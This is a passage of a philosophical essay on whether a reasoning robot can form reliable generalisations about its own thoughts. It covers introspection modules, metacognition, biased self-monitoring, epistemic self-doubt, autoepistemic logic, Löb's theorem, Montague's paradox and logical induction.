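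The two also differ over what language the robot should think in. According to Schubert, McCarthy's work on robot consciousness uses first-order logic, which has built-in ways to say "all" and "some". Schubert wants the robot's language to be closer to English and to include words such as "most", "usually" and "probably". These words are useful for self-generalisations because a single accurate guess refutes "all my quick guesses are too low", while "some of my quick guesses are too low" tells the robot very little. Schubert's imagined robot believes that it rarely gets jokes, and infers that it probably won't get the next one either.

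Neither of them explains how the robot would arrive at such a belief. McCarthy would like a theorem prover to notice that it is slow because it keeps proving equivalent results, but to do that it would have to recognise many different proofs as being of one kind. Schubert thinks no system can be fully self-aware in the human sense unless it can summarise its own experience like this, and he is puzzled by how people do it. A small demonstration that Aaron Kaplan built with Schubert's general reasoning system, EPILOG, shows why having knowledge in the right form isn't enough. When a user asked what it could do, EPILOG answered, falsely, that it could help people solve transportation problems. The programmers had supplied that statement to show that the program could use it, and EPILOG had no experience of its own to check it against.

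### Other ways to build the module

Kammerer and Frankish treat introspection as an engineering problem. They start with a mind that can perceive, believe and desire but can't introspect, and ask what devices one could add. Their working definition leaves a designer many choices, because it requires only that the system represent its own current mental states in a way it can use to control its ongoing behaviour.

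One choice is how directly the device responds to the states it represents. A mercury thermometer responds directly to temperature, while a weather app on a phone gets its reading through a long chain of steps. Nichols and Stich's mechanism is direct, like the thermometer. Kammerer and Frankish imagine an indirect one, in creatures that can't detect their emotions directly. A hidden process monitors their behaviour for signs of anger, such as raised voices and rapid gestures, and when it finds them, it makes the creatures see the colour red. A device that monitors behaviour would be of little use for detecting the robot's abandoned plans, which never show up in what it does.

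The device's output can also be more like a belief or more like a sensation. The robot can sort and count beliefs such as "I made a quick guess" straight away, but it would first have to interpret a vague sense of unease. Modules can also vary in flexibility. If the robot began to suspect that its guesses depended on the light, a flexible module could start recording the light level. But a module that can change its own categories may change what "quick guess" means, and then the robot can't safely compare this month's entries with last month's.

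Kammerer and Frankish call the distinctions and descriptions available to a device its "repertoire", which needn't resemble the human one. A device could sort thoughts by how much energy they use, for example. Kammerer and Frankish also imagine a "controller", a creature that introspects its states only as abilities to do things. A human who remembers a bank card's PIN is aware of knowing a number, but a controller is aware only of being able to withdraw money. At the canal, it would notice that it could no longer get through the gate. It could learn when it tends to lose abilities, but it couldn't learn that its beliefs about gates are unreliable, because it doesn't represent them as beliefs.

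Finally, the robot could have more than one introspective device, and the devices might disagree. Nichols and Stich allow for this in people, because in their account both the Monitoring Mechanism and the theory of mind can produce beliefs of the form "I believe that p". They don't say which takes priority when they conflict. In the robot, the log might show that it guessed, while its general picture of itself as a careful planner suggests it must have checked. A sensible designer would normally give priority to the log.

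### Monitoring without concepts of mental states

Kammerer and Frankish don't require an introspective device to represent mental states *as* mental states. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), the philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that many animals and young children monitor their thinking without such representations. She calls this procedural metacognition. While an animal works on a task, unconscious processes pick up cues such as how quickly an answer comes. These cues produce a feeling of confidence or doubt, which guides what the animal does next. The animal can do this without having the concept of knowledge or thinking about its own mind.

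Some of her evidence comes from an experiment in which rats smelled a mixture of odours and had to identify the dominant one. The reward came several seconds later, and in the meantime the rats could give up and start again. They tended to abandon the trials in which they were likely to be wrong. They can't have been responding to the smell alone, because the same mixture sometimes led to a correct choice and sometimes to a mistake, and they behaved differently in the two cases. This counts against critics' suspicion that animals in such experiments have merely learned which stimuli pay off. In another study, three-and-a-half-year-olds tried to remember which object went with which animal. Their stated confidence was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong, but when they were right they looked longer at the smileys that stood for high confidence.

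This is good evidence that a system can monitor its thinking without being able to describe it. It is less clear whether such a system could also form self-generalisations. Proust says that an agent has to learn how likely it is to succeed at a given type of task, and keep revising that estimate. The robot could do something similar by storing a single number for gates, raising it after a right guess and lowering it after a wrong one. When the number is low, the robot would slow down and take a second image. Its past guesses would then affect how it treats the next one, which is much of what a self-generalisation is for.

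But the number isn't a conclusion about the robot's guesses. If the lock-keeper mentions that the gate was bright green until last week, and that the old paint confused cameras, the robot can't infer that its earlier mistakes no longer count. It also can't tell the dispatcher what it has learned, or ask whether the same problem affects its guesses about doors. To do any of this, it has to represent its guesses as guesses. Procedural metacognition alone therefore doesn't produce self-generalisations as defined here, though it can serve some of the same purposes within one type of task.

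A designer could combine the two. Proust notes that people use their beliefs and theories about their own minds to interpret their feelings of confidence. The robot's module could likewise record the strength of the confidence signal with each guess. The robot might then discover that its confidence about gates is reliable at noon but unreliable at dusk.

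## Why induction over one's own thoughts is hard

Once the robot has logged a label and an outcome for every guess, a simple way to generalise is to count. If a share r of the A-thoughts it has observed were B, it concludes that about r of all its A-thoughts are B. For example, if 180 of its 200 quick guesses about gates were right, it concludes that about 90% of all such guesses are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes this as the probabilistic form of a method whose universal form goes from observing a number of white swans to concluding that "All swans are white".

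The robot also has to apply its general conclusion to the guess it is making now. Pollock, in *Probable Probabilities*, calls this step the statistical syllogism. He writes prob(F/G) for the probability that a G is an F. If c is a G and prob(F/G) is at least r, where r is more than 0.5, then there is a defeasible reason to believe that c is an F. The reason gets stronger as r rises. Pollock's example is a newspaper report that the President is visiting Guatemala. You believe the report, though you don't believe everything in print, because you believe that reports of this kind in newspapers of this kind tend to be true. The robot can trust its new guess about a gate on the same grounds.

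Both steps work well for swans. A naturalist can count swans without changing their colour, and a colleague can go to the lake and count them again. The robot can't rely on either of these things when it counts its own thoughts.

### Which thoughts count as alike

A guess belongs to many kinds. When the robot guessed at 9:14 that the canal gate was open, it made a quick guess, a guess about a gate and a guess on a Tuesday. Each kind has its own error rate, but the robot can't calculate the error rate for a combination of kinds from their separate rates. Suppose that 10% of its quick guesses are wrong, and 20% of its guesses at dusk. As Pollock points out, the probability calculus then allows any error rate between 0 and 100% for quick guesses at dusk.

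The usual advice is to use the narrowest class for which one has a figure. Pollock adds that more specific information can defeat a conclusion drawn from a broader class. If 90% of the robot's quick guesses are right overall, but it learns that they are less reliable at dusk, it can no longer use the 90% figure to justify trusting a guess made at dusk. However, narrower classes contain fewer cases. The robot's log may contain 200 quick guesses about gates and only three about gates at dusk in the rain. Pollock argues that the robot can then make a defeasible estimate of the unknown probability from the ones it knows, and revise it when it has more data.

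Some kinds don't support induction, however many cases there are. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* introduces the problem with two inferences of the same form. Finding that a piece of copper conducts electricity helps to confirm that all copper does, but finding that a man in the room is a third son does nothing to confirm that all the men in the room are third sons.

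Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is either green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the evidence for "all emeralds are green" fits "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations predict different colours for an emerald first examined after t. Pollock notes in *Rational Cognition* that anyone who accepted both would have to conclude, absurdly, that nobody will ever examine a new emerald after t. The example refuted a rule that virtually all epistemologists had once accepted, that any A that is B confirms "All As are Bs". The rule must be restricted to projectible properties, which include green but not grue.

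The form of a definition can't show whether a property is projectible. The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but whether a word needs such a definition depends on which words a language starts with. Goodman showed this with a second word, "bleen", for things that are examined before t and blue, or not so examined and green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen", which also mentions a time.

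As an invented mental counterpart to "grue", call a thought "chound" if it is either checked and sound or unchecked and unsound. Suppose that someone has checked fifty of the robot's guesses about gates and found them all sound, and therefore also chound. "All my guesses about gates are sound" and "all my guesses about gates are chound" fit the log equally well, but they disagree about every unchecked guess. In one respect this is worse than "grue", because looking at a new emerald after t can distinguish "green" from "grue", whereas checking a guess can't distinguish "sound" from "chound". Once the guess is checked, a sound result fits both generalisations and an unsound result refutes both.

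"Chound" is also less far-fetched than "grue", because whether the robot checks a guess may well be connected with whether the guess is right, whereas looking at an emerald doesn't affect its colour. If the robot guesses that a gate is open, it goes there and finds out, but if it guesses that the gate is shut, it takes another route and never learns whether it was right. Its checked guesses could therefore all be right even if most of its guesses of "shut" are wrong.

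Goodman's own solution was to choose, between two hypotheses with equally good records, the one whose word is better "entrenched", meaning that people have used it in more past predictions. People have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so the "green" hypothesis is preferred. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Goodman's solution also has a drawback for a new robot, which hasn't made any predictions yet and so would have to borrow its categories from its designer.

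*Material Induction* (2021) proposes that background facts about a subject, rather than the form of an inference, determine which inductions are good. This is probably the most useful advice for the robot. Because it knows a little about cameras, it has reason to sort its guesses by how much light there was, but not by the day of the week. But many of the facts it needs are about the inner workings of its own quick modules, which it can't observe through introspection.

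A general test of projectibility would be better, but nobody has one. In *The Logic of Projectibility*, Pollock proves theorems about which logical combinations of projectible conditions are themselves projectible, and they indicate that few complex ones are. He still says in *Probable Probabilities* that no one has a good analysis of projectibility. In practice, the robot can treat its categories as provisional and split a category whenever two parts of it have different error rates, though this only improves the categories it thinks of splitting.

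### Thoughts the monitor misses

Even with good categories, the robot can generalise only from the thoughts its monitor records, and a monitor that takes readings at fixed intervals will miss many of the quickest ones.

In an invented example, the robot has 1,000 thoughts in one week, 800 fast and 200 slow. It gets 10% of the fast ones and 5% of the slow ones wrong. Its monitor records 10% of the fast thoughts and 90% of the slow ones.

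| | Fast | Slow | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 80 | 10 | 90 (9%) |
| Recorded thoughts | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Recorded errors | 8 | 9 | 17 (6.5%) |

The robot concludes that 6.5% of its thoughts are wrong, when the true figure is 9%. Every record in its log is accurate, and the log gives the right error rate for each kind of thought. The overall estimate is too low because fast thoughts make up 80% of the robot's thinking but only 31% of its log. Keeping the log for longer wouldn't correct this, because ten such weeks would give 170 errors in 2,600 records, which is still 6.5%.

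The remedy is to weight the records. If the monitor catches one fast thought in ten, each recorded fast thought should count as ten. The robot divides each count by the share recorded:

fast errors: 8 / 0.1 = 80

slow errors: 9 / 0.9 = 10

error rate: (80 + 10) / 1,000 = 9%

To estimate its overall error rate by weighting fast and slow thoughts, the robot has to know what share of each its monitor records. For the fast thoughts, a counter that goes up by one whenever the quick module produces a guess would be enough, and would take much less memory than a full record of each guess. The weighted estimate still depends heavily on chance, because one extra error among the recorded fast thoughts raises it by a percentage point, while one extra error among the slow ones raises it by only about a tenth of a point.

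Weighting also assumes that within each kind, the monitor is as likely to catch a right thought as a wrong one. Suppose surprises trigger many of its recordings, so that 40 of the 80 fast thoughts in the log are errors. Without weighting, the robot would put its error rate at 49 in 260, or 19%. With weighting, it would count 400 fast errors and 10 slow ones and arrive at 41%, a much worse estimate. Similarly, someone who remembers the one evening she left the front door unlocked, but none of the thousand evenings she locked it, would overestimate how often she forgets.

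If the robot discovers that its monitor is more likely to record some thoughts than others, it has what Pollock calls an undercutting defeater. This is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, which may still be true, whereas a rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. If the robot knows that its log is unrepresentative but not in what way, it should stop relying on the 6.5% figure, even though it has no better one.

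Weighting cannot help with the guesses of "shut", because the log contains no outcomes for them. To learn how accurate these guesses are, the robot would occasionally have to travel to a gate it believes is shut. It could do this for one such guess in twenty, chosen at random, and accept that some parcels will be late.

### Habits that change once the reasoner knows about them

Suppose the robot has the right figures and responds by double-checking its fast thoughts, which halves their errors from 80 to 40. With the 10 errors in its slow thoughts, it now makes 50 errors in 1,000 thoughts, or 5%. Its generalisation that about 9% of its thoughts are wrong is no longer true, because the robot changed how it thinks in response.

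Observing itself more carefully won't stop a reasoner's way of thinking from changing, because changing it is one of the main reasons to introspect. Pollock points out that a person's machine table, which lists how one mental state leads to another, also changes for other reasons. A stroke can leave someone unable to retrieve the names of vegetables, with the rest of their language intact. The hippocampus, which the brain needs for remembering events, isn't fully developed until about the age of three. Pollock thinks small changes probably happen often, or even all the time.

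He uses this to argue that a person can't be identical to a virtual machine, because any change to the table strictly produces a different machine, while the person stays the same. The same problem affects generalisations about oneself. When the robot concludes "my quick guesses run short", "my" covers its whole working life, but the pattern may belong to only one of the machines it has been.

The robot can deal with part of the problem by dating its generalisations as it dates its beliefs, for example "In March, before I started double-checking, 10% of my fast thoughts were wrong". It has to record what it was doing at the time as well as the month. Otherwise it might see that its error rate is down to 5%, decide that double-checking is a waste of time, and stop, and its error rate would rise again. To avoid this, it should record its first guess as well as the corrected one. If 10% of the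 first guesses are still wrong, the checks are still worth making.

But a dated generalisation doesn't tell the robot how it thinks now. It may have very few records from after its last change of habit, and if it includes older ones, the generalisation will partly describe habits it no longer has. To make decisions, the robot needs a conditional, such as "if I left this guess unchecked, there would be a 10% chance that it was wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that lawlike generalisations support such conditionals and accidental ones don't. "All copper conducts electricity" implies that the thing in your hand would conduct if it were copper, but even if everyone in a room is a third son, another man wouldn't become one by entering it. The robot can't tell from its log alone which sort of generalisation its 10% is. It may even have started to guess more carelessly because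 it knows that a check will follow.

### Conclusions that cover themselves

Unlike a generalisation about swans, a generalisation about the robot's own conclusions applies to itself, because it is one of those conclusions. This is fairly harmless if the robot concludes that 9% of its conclusions are wrong, since it can infer that this one is probably among the 91% that are right. But if it concludes that most of its conclusions about its own thinking are wrong, it has a reason to reject that very conclusion, and once it does, the reason is gone. The robot can avoid this problem by generalising about a narrower class that excludes the generalisation itself, such as its guesses about gates, but then it learns nothing about how well it generalises.

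Self-generalisations also affect the beliefs that they cover. Suppose the robot is more than 99% confident that the canal gate is open, and it knows that it is this confident. It then learns that it is wrong more than 5% of the time when it is this sure of something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* shows why the robot can't simply add this modest doubt to its other beliefs. Let q be "the gate is open" and P(q) the robot's confidence in q. The doubt is then:

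P[(P(q) > 0.99 and q is false) or (P(q) < 0.01 and q is true)] > 0.05

Because the robot is certain that its confidence is above 99%, only the first half of the bracket can apply. It must therefore think the gate is more than 5% likely to be shut. But then its confidence that the gate is open is below 95%, which contradicts the 99% it started with. The dispatcher could believe the same thing about the robot without contradiction.

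The obvious response is for the robot to become less confident about the gate, but according to the encyclopedia entry, its reason for doing so is surprisingly hard to state. The reason ought to be that its present confidence is unreliable, which the robot can't consistently believe. The philosophers Egan and Elga suggest that it can believe it *has been* unreliable and revise on that basis. The entry's objection is that a past fault gives the robot no reason to change its mind unless the fault is still there.

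A strictly coherent reasoner also cannot easily learn from its track record. The *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* cite a 1982 result by A. P. Dawid, which implies that a coherent forecaster making successive predictions must not let a finite record of poor calibration change how it forecasts, however bad the record looks. If the robot were such a forecaster and had been right only 70 times out of 100 when it said "90%", it would have to carry on as before.

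Some philosophers also defend a principle called self-respect, which says that if I believe q to degree x, then x is how strongly I should believe it. But a doctor who diagnoses an embolism and then realises that she hasn't slept for 36 hours ought to think that her confidence is too high. In *Second-Guessing*, Roush (2009) rejects unconditional self-respect, along with the assumption that people know their own beliefs perfectly, and develops a framework for coherently using information about one's own reliability.

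The robot's designer can get much of the benefit by keeping the quick module's confidence separate from the reasoning part's. Suppose the quick module reports that it is 99% sure the gate is open. The reasoning part checks the log, finds that the module has been right 91% of the time when it reported 99%, and adopts 91% as its own confidence. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they belong to different states. The encyclopedia discusses a similar idea, in which you match your confidence to that of a perfectly rational agent in your situation. Here the robot uses the log in place of that agent, and it should treat the 91% as open to revision if it gets further evidence.

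The robot also reached the 91% by reasoning, so it could ask how often such corrections are right, but it can't keep doing this forever. Pollock argues that if reasoners had to consult an explicit rule before forming any belief, they would first need justified beliefs about what the rule was and how it applied, which would require consulting further rules, without end. At some point the robot has to follow a procedure without first reasoning about whether to follow it. Roush's framework is meant to provide a principled way of knowing when to stop second-guessing oneself, but even with a good stopping rule, the robot leaves its last step unexamined.

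### Checking with the same mind

All the figures so far depend on the log correctly showing which thoughts were wrong, but the robot fills in that part of the log too. If its checks detect only half of its 90 errors, it will find 45 errors in 1,000 thoughts and estimate its error rate at 4.5%. Weighting can't correct this, because the log lists the missed errors as successes.

Checking twice may not help either. Suppose a quick look at a gate gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the second look goes wrong independently of the first, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But if a smudge on the lens causes all the mistakes, the second look will repeat them, and both will be wrong 10% of the time. A robot that judged its checks by how often they confirmed its guesses would prefer these useless second looks, which always agree with the first, to independent ones, which disagree with it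 18% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a pilot in a similar position. She recalculates her fuel and concludes that she has more than enough to reach an airport fifty miles beyond the one she had planned on. Then she notices that she is flying at 10,500 feet, where a shortage of oxygen can impair people's judgement, usually without their realising it at first. If she repeated the calculation, she would be relying on the same possibly impaired judgement. A better check would be a pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and measures the oxygen in the blood.

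She could also radio someone on the ground. The philosopher David Christensen points out that this kind of doubt is specific to the person who has it. Someone on the ground who did the same calculation from the same instrument readings would have no reason to distrust the answer. By contrast, learning that a red light is shining on a cloth that looks red undermines anyone's belief, on looking at it, that the cloth is red.

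Outside feedback is therefore the best remedy, and the robot gets it on its guesses about gates whenever it reaches one. The feedback still has to pass through the robot's senses, just as the pilot has to read the oximeter with her eyes. Feedback helps because it is unlikely to go wrong at the same time and in the same way as the original guess. A second sensor inside the robot, such as a bumper that registers contact with the gate, could be a better check than a dispatcher looking at the picture from the robot's smudged camera.

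People can do some of this checking internally. In *Rational Cognition*, Pollock argues that people who know how to do something can also tell, though not with complete reliability, when they are doing it wrong. A golfer notices that a bad swing "feels wrong", and speakers can recognise their own ungrammatical sentences. But an action feels wrong when it departs from what the person has learned, so a golfer who learned a bad swing will not feel that anything is wrong.

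Pollock also describes a puzzle with four cards, each with a colour on one side and a suit on the other. They show red, black, a spade and a diamond, and people must say which cards to turn over to test whether all the red cards are diamonds. Most choose the red card and the diamond. They should choose the red card and the spade, because a spade with red on the other side would disprove the claim, whereas the diamond can't disprove it whatever its colour. Pollock stresses that people see their mistake once they hear this explanation, and he concludes that they knew how to solve the problem all along. It is encouraging that a mind can recognise an error it has just made, but here someone else had to point the error out.

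The robot can't use its log to prove that the log is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that defending induction by saying that it has usually worked in the past begs the question, and a robot that trusts its log because it has seldom found a mistake there makes the same kind of argument. Pollock takes it as a basic fact about how people's minds work that remembering something makes it defeasibly reasonable to believe it, and he doesn't try to prove that memory is reliable. The robot can likewise start by trusting its log until something counts against it, but a robot with an unreliable log would start the same way.

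Feedback can also be misleading. The pilot may have plenty of oxygen and may have done her calculation correctly, in which case her worry about the altitude will make her give up a well-founded belief. Philosophers disagree about what she should think. Richard Feldman argues that she can't reasonably believe "I have enough fuel, but my evidence doesn't support that". Timothy Williamson argues that evidence can make a claim very probable while also making it very probable that the evidence gives the claim little support. The pilot can decide what to do without settling this, because landing at the nearer airport is a minor inconvenience if she was right about the fuel and may save her life if she was wrong.

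Feedback on the labels in the log is much harder to get. When the robot reaches the gate, it learns that its belief was false, but it doesn't learn whether the belief came from a quick guess or a slow calculation. An engineer could find out by looking up which module was running at the time. Nobody has a record like that for a person, so psychologists have had to find less direct ways to detect people's mistakes about their own minds.

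## What logic allows a reasoner to believe about all its beliefs

Much of the robot's trouble so far comes from its log, which has gaps, biases and missed errors. Suppose instead the log is perfect, so the robot always knows exactly what it believes and what it doesn't. Logicians have proved that even an idealised reasoner of this kind can't consistently hold certain general beliefs about its own beliefs.

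### Knowing exactly what one believes

The computer scientist Robert Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, models an ideally rational agent that reasons about its own beliefs. He calls the system autoepistemic logic. His example is a man who is sure that he has no elder brother. Nobody ever told him so, but he believes that if he had an elder brother, he would know. He notices that he doesn't believe he has one, and concludes that he hasn't. Write b for "I have an elder brother" and Bb for "I believe that b":

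b → Bb (if I had one, I would believe it)

¬Bb (I don't believe it)

so ¬b (I don't have one)

The second line comes from introspection. If the man's mother now mentions a son she gave up for adoption, he comes to believe b and gives up both the second line and the conclusion.

Moore also defines what such an agent may believe. Take a set of premises A. A set of beliefs T is a "stable expansion" of A if T contains exactly the sentences that follow logically from these three things together:

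- the premises in A
- Bp, for every sentence p that is in T
- ¬Bp, for every sentence p that is not in T

Because T appears in its own definition, the agent can't simply build it up from A. It has to propose a complete set of beliefs and check that the definition yields the same set. The definition includes A because, as Konolige (1992) explains, an agent could know exactly what it believes and still hold beliefs that its premises don't support. Moore therefore requires every belief to follow from the premises together with assumptions about what the agent believes.

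A set of premises can have one stable expansion, several or none:

| Only premise | Stable expansions |
|---|---|
| If I had an elder brother, I would believe it | One, in which I have no elder brother |
| If I believe the gate is open, it is open | Two, one with the belief that it is open and one without |
| If I don't believe the gate is open, it is open | None |

The second premise lets the robot believe that the gate is open merely because it believes it. Under the third premise, every candidate set of beliefs fails. If the robot doesn't believe that the gate is open, it notices this and has to conclude that the gate is open. But once it believes that, the premise no longer supports the belief.

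Moore's agent also believes, for every sentence p, "if I believe p, then p is true". If p is among its beliefs, this follows from p. If p isn't, the agent knows that it doesn't believe p, so the "if" part is false and the conditional holds trivially. The agent therefore believes that each of its beliefs, taken individually, is true, even if its premises come from a bad map. Rieger (2015) points out in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic* that it would be a mistake to expect even an ideal agent to actually be infallible.

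The agent also can't believe some truths about itself. Rieger discusses sentences such as "The sun is shining and I don't believe it is shining", which pose a puzzle named after a different Moore, the philosopher G. E. Moore. This sentence could be true of a robot in a windowless depot. But if the robot believed it, it would believe that the sun was shining and notice that belief, which would contradict the second half of the sentence.

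No real robot could fully match this ideal, because once its beliefs include ordinary arithmetic, no program can list everything that doesn't follow from them. In *Possible-World Semantics For Autoepistemic Logic*, Moore (1984) acknowledged that even proving that suitable sets of beliefs exist was difficult in the original system, and he proposed another way to interpret that system.

### Why a reasoner can't vouch for everything it proves

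Believing oneself infallible is harmful when a statement depends on what one will believe. The logician Raymond Smullyan builds puzzles around such statements in *Forever Undecided*. Every native of his imaginary island is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A visitor who believes these rules meets a native who tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight."

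Suppose the visitor is what Smullyan calls conceited, meaning that for every p he believes "if I believe p, then p is true". He reasons that if the native were a knave, the native's statement would be false, so he himself would come to believe that the native was a knight. Since he thinks his beliefs are always true, the native would then have to be a knight. So the visitor concludes that the native is a knight, which makes the native's statement false. The native is therefore a knave, and the visitor's assumption that his beliefs are always true has led him to a false belief. A visitor who had never held a false belief, but didn't assume this about himself, would have no reason to conclude that the native is a knight.

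Moore's agent is conceited in this way, and it has a problem if its premises include anything like the native's statement. Suppose the agent accepts k ↔ ¬Bk, where k means "the native is a knight". Then k is true exactly when the agent doesn't believe it, and the agent has no stable expansion.

Löb's theorem, which M. H. Löb proved in the 1950s, is a more general result about trusting one's own conclusions. Smullyan explains it through a visitor who comes to the island for a cure. His doctor has told him that the cure will work if he believes it will. He trusts the doctor but has no reason to think he will ever believe the cure will work. Then a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

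Write c for "the cure will work". By the rules of the island, the visitor believes k ↔ (Bk → c). Smullyan assumes that the visitor draws every logical consequence of his beliefs, that he comes to notice each belief he has, and that he knows both of these facts about himself. The visitor can then reason as follows:

1. Bk → B(Bk → c). If I believe he is a knight, I will believe what he said.
2. Bk → BBk. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight.
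3. Bk → Bc. Putting these together, I will believe that the cure will work.
4. Bc → c. If I believe that the cure will work, it will, as the doctor told me.
5. Bk → c. So if I believe he is a knight, the cure will work.
6. k. That is exactly what he said, so he is a knight.
7. Bk. I now believe that he is a knight.
8. c. So the cure will work.

The visitor ends up believing in the cure without learning anything about sulphur baths.

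A mathematical system can do the same without a native. Read Bp as "this system can prove p". Kurt Gödel's method of encoding sentences as numbers makes it possible to construct, for any sentence c, a sentence k that the system can prove equivalent to Bk → c. The eight steps then establish Löb's theorem. Writing ⊢ for "the system proves", it is:

If ⊢ Bc → c, then ⊢ c.

Now let c be "0 = 1". A system that proved "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove "if I can prove it, it is true" for every statement, but only for the statements it can prove anyway. Since 0 isn't 1, the conditional about 0 = 1 amounts to "I can't prove that 0 = 1", which is equivalent to "I am consistent". So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

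None of this suggests that the system is unreliable. Smullyan stresses that mathematicians can prove that arithmetic is consistent, though not within arithmetic itself. Similarly, an engineer with axioms stronger than the robot's might prove that a theorem-proving robot never proves a falsehood. She would need still stronger axioms to prove the same about herself.

A complete record of past beliefs wouldn't help either. In a later puzzle in *Forever Undecided*, the reasoner eventually knows, for every past day, what he did and didn't believe that day. A native again tells him that he will never believe the native is a knight. If the reasoner is consistent, he never believes the native is a knight. To prove that he also never believes the native is a knave, Smullyan needs a stronger assumption, called ω-consistency. A reasoner violates it if he believes that he will believe something on some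 day, but also comes to believe, for each day, that he doesn't believe it on that day. An ω-consistent reasoner therefore never decides whether the native is a knight or a knave.

### Knowledge and belief as properties of sentences

These reasoners mostly consider one sentence at a time, but a self-generalisation covers many. To generalise about its beliefs, the robot needs to treat them as things it can count. The natural way is to give every sentence a name and make "known" or "believed" a property that named sentences can have. The robot can then write "for every sentence x, if I know x, then x is true". Alternatively, "I know that" can be an operator that goes in front of a sentence, like "not", but this doesn't by itself let the robot talk about all sentences.

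The logician Richard Montague showed in 1963 that the first approach leads to a contradiction under assumptions that look harmless. Write K("p") for "I know the sentence p", and suppose that:

- whatever the reasoner knows is true, so K("p") → p
- the reasoner knows this about each sentence
- the reasoner knows whatever follows logically from what it knows
- the reasoner knows some basic arithmetic

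With arithmetic and Gödel's method, one can construct a sentence d equivalent to ¬K("d"). In English, d is "I do not know this sentence." In a simple version of the argument, if the reasoner knows d, then d is true, so the reasoner doesn't know d, which is a contradiction. Therefore the reasoner doesn't know d. That is what d states, so d is true. The reasoner knows everything this proof uses, so it can carry out the proof and come to know d. It then both knows d and doesn't know it. Smullyan's visitor could have escaped by doubting the rules of the island, but here the sentence comes from arithmetic.

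Richmond Thomason extended the result to belief in 1980. He assumed that the reasoner notices its own beliefs and believes, for each sentence, that if it believes the sentence, then the sentence is true. He didn't assume that the reasoner's beliefs are true, since beliefs can be false. The paradoxical sentence becomes "I do not believe this sentence." The reasoner derives this sentence as before, notices that it now believes it, and infers that the sentence is false. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) summarises the result as showing that an ideal believer with consistent beliefs can't accept even Robinson's arithmetic, a very weak theory of whole numbers.

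Thomason's proof assumes a reasoner that believes all its beliefs are true. For belief, this is the obvious assumption to give up, because a reasoner that thinks it may be wrong avoids the contradiction. The corresponding assumption about knowledge is harder to give up, because nothing false can be known, and any competent reasoner should be aware of that.

These results led many researchers to prefer operators. But Perlis, in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, shows that operators are no safer once the language allows equally powerful self-reference. Ahrenbach (2024) finds that most standard logics of knowledge and belief fail for Smullyan's self-referential reasoners, and identifies some that don't. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, argues that philosophers have neglected the predicate approach without good reason. The robot's designer therefore has to limit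 either the sentences the robot can form about itself or what it assumes about its own knowledge, whichever notation she chooses.

### Predicting one's own future thoughts

A reasoner might also try to predict its future beliefs. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no machine can fully predict its own future states. Suppose that at 9:00 the robot begins to calculate a complete description of its state at 9:05. That state includes the results of all the calculations it makes by then, including the prediction itself. To finish before 9:05, the robot would have to know the result of its calculation before calculating it. If it finishes after 9:05, it has a record of its past instead of a prediction.

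A separate, faster machine could predict what the robot will do, as long as it didn't tell the robot its prediction. A robot built to defy predictions would turn right if the machine told it "you will turn left".

Popper's argument applies to machines whose future depends on calculations they haven't finished. A machine that did nothing but store the forecast "I will be idle" could predict its future correctly. The argument also doesn't rule out rough predictions. The robot can infer from its log that about 9% of tomorrow's thoughts will be wrong without knowing what any of them will be.

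Takács reports that Popper derived the impossibility from Gödel's work, then goes further and concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself. That doesn't seem to follow, because the robot's program could fix all its future states even though the robot can't work them out in time. The narrower claim, that no calculator can predict its own future, is much safer. The biologist John Maynard Smith calls it reasonable in his London Review of Books review of Popper's later book *The Open Universe*.

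### Knowing one's own probabilities

The paradoxes so far depend on a reasoner either holding a belief or not. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proves that a reasoner that holds beliefs to different degrees can do better. It constructs an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises those probabilities each "day" as it learns new theorems.

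"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% corresponds to a price of 70 cents. A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while calculating trades reasonably fast and risking only a limited amount.

Such a reasoner learns what its own probabilities are. Write P(φ) for the probability it gives today to a sentence φ, and choose two bounds, a and b. The introspection theorem is then roughly:

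if a + δ < P(φ) < b − δ, then P("a < P(φ) < b") > 1 − ε

if P(φ) ≤ a − δ or P(φ) ≥ b + δ, then P("a < P(φ) < b") < ε

Both δ and ε shrink towards zero as the days pass. For example, if the reasoner gives 70% to "the gate is open", it eventually becomes almost certain that this probability lies between 60% and 80%. Otherwise a trader could keep buying cheap shares in true sentences about the reasoner's prices. But if the probability is extremely close to 80%, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the reasoner can tell whether the probability is above or below 80%.

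This small gap is what saves the reasoner from paradox. Consider the sentence "My probability for this sentence today is below 80%." If its price is 70 cents, the sentence is true and the share will pay $1, so traders buy and push the price up. If its price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and the share is worthless, so they sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any such threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the probability converges on p:

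P(χ) → p, where χ is the sentence "P(χ) < p"

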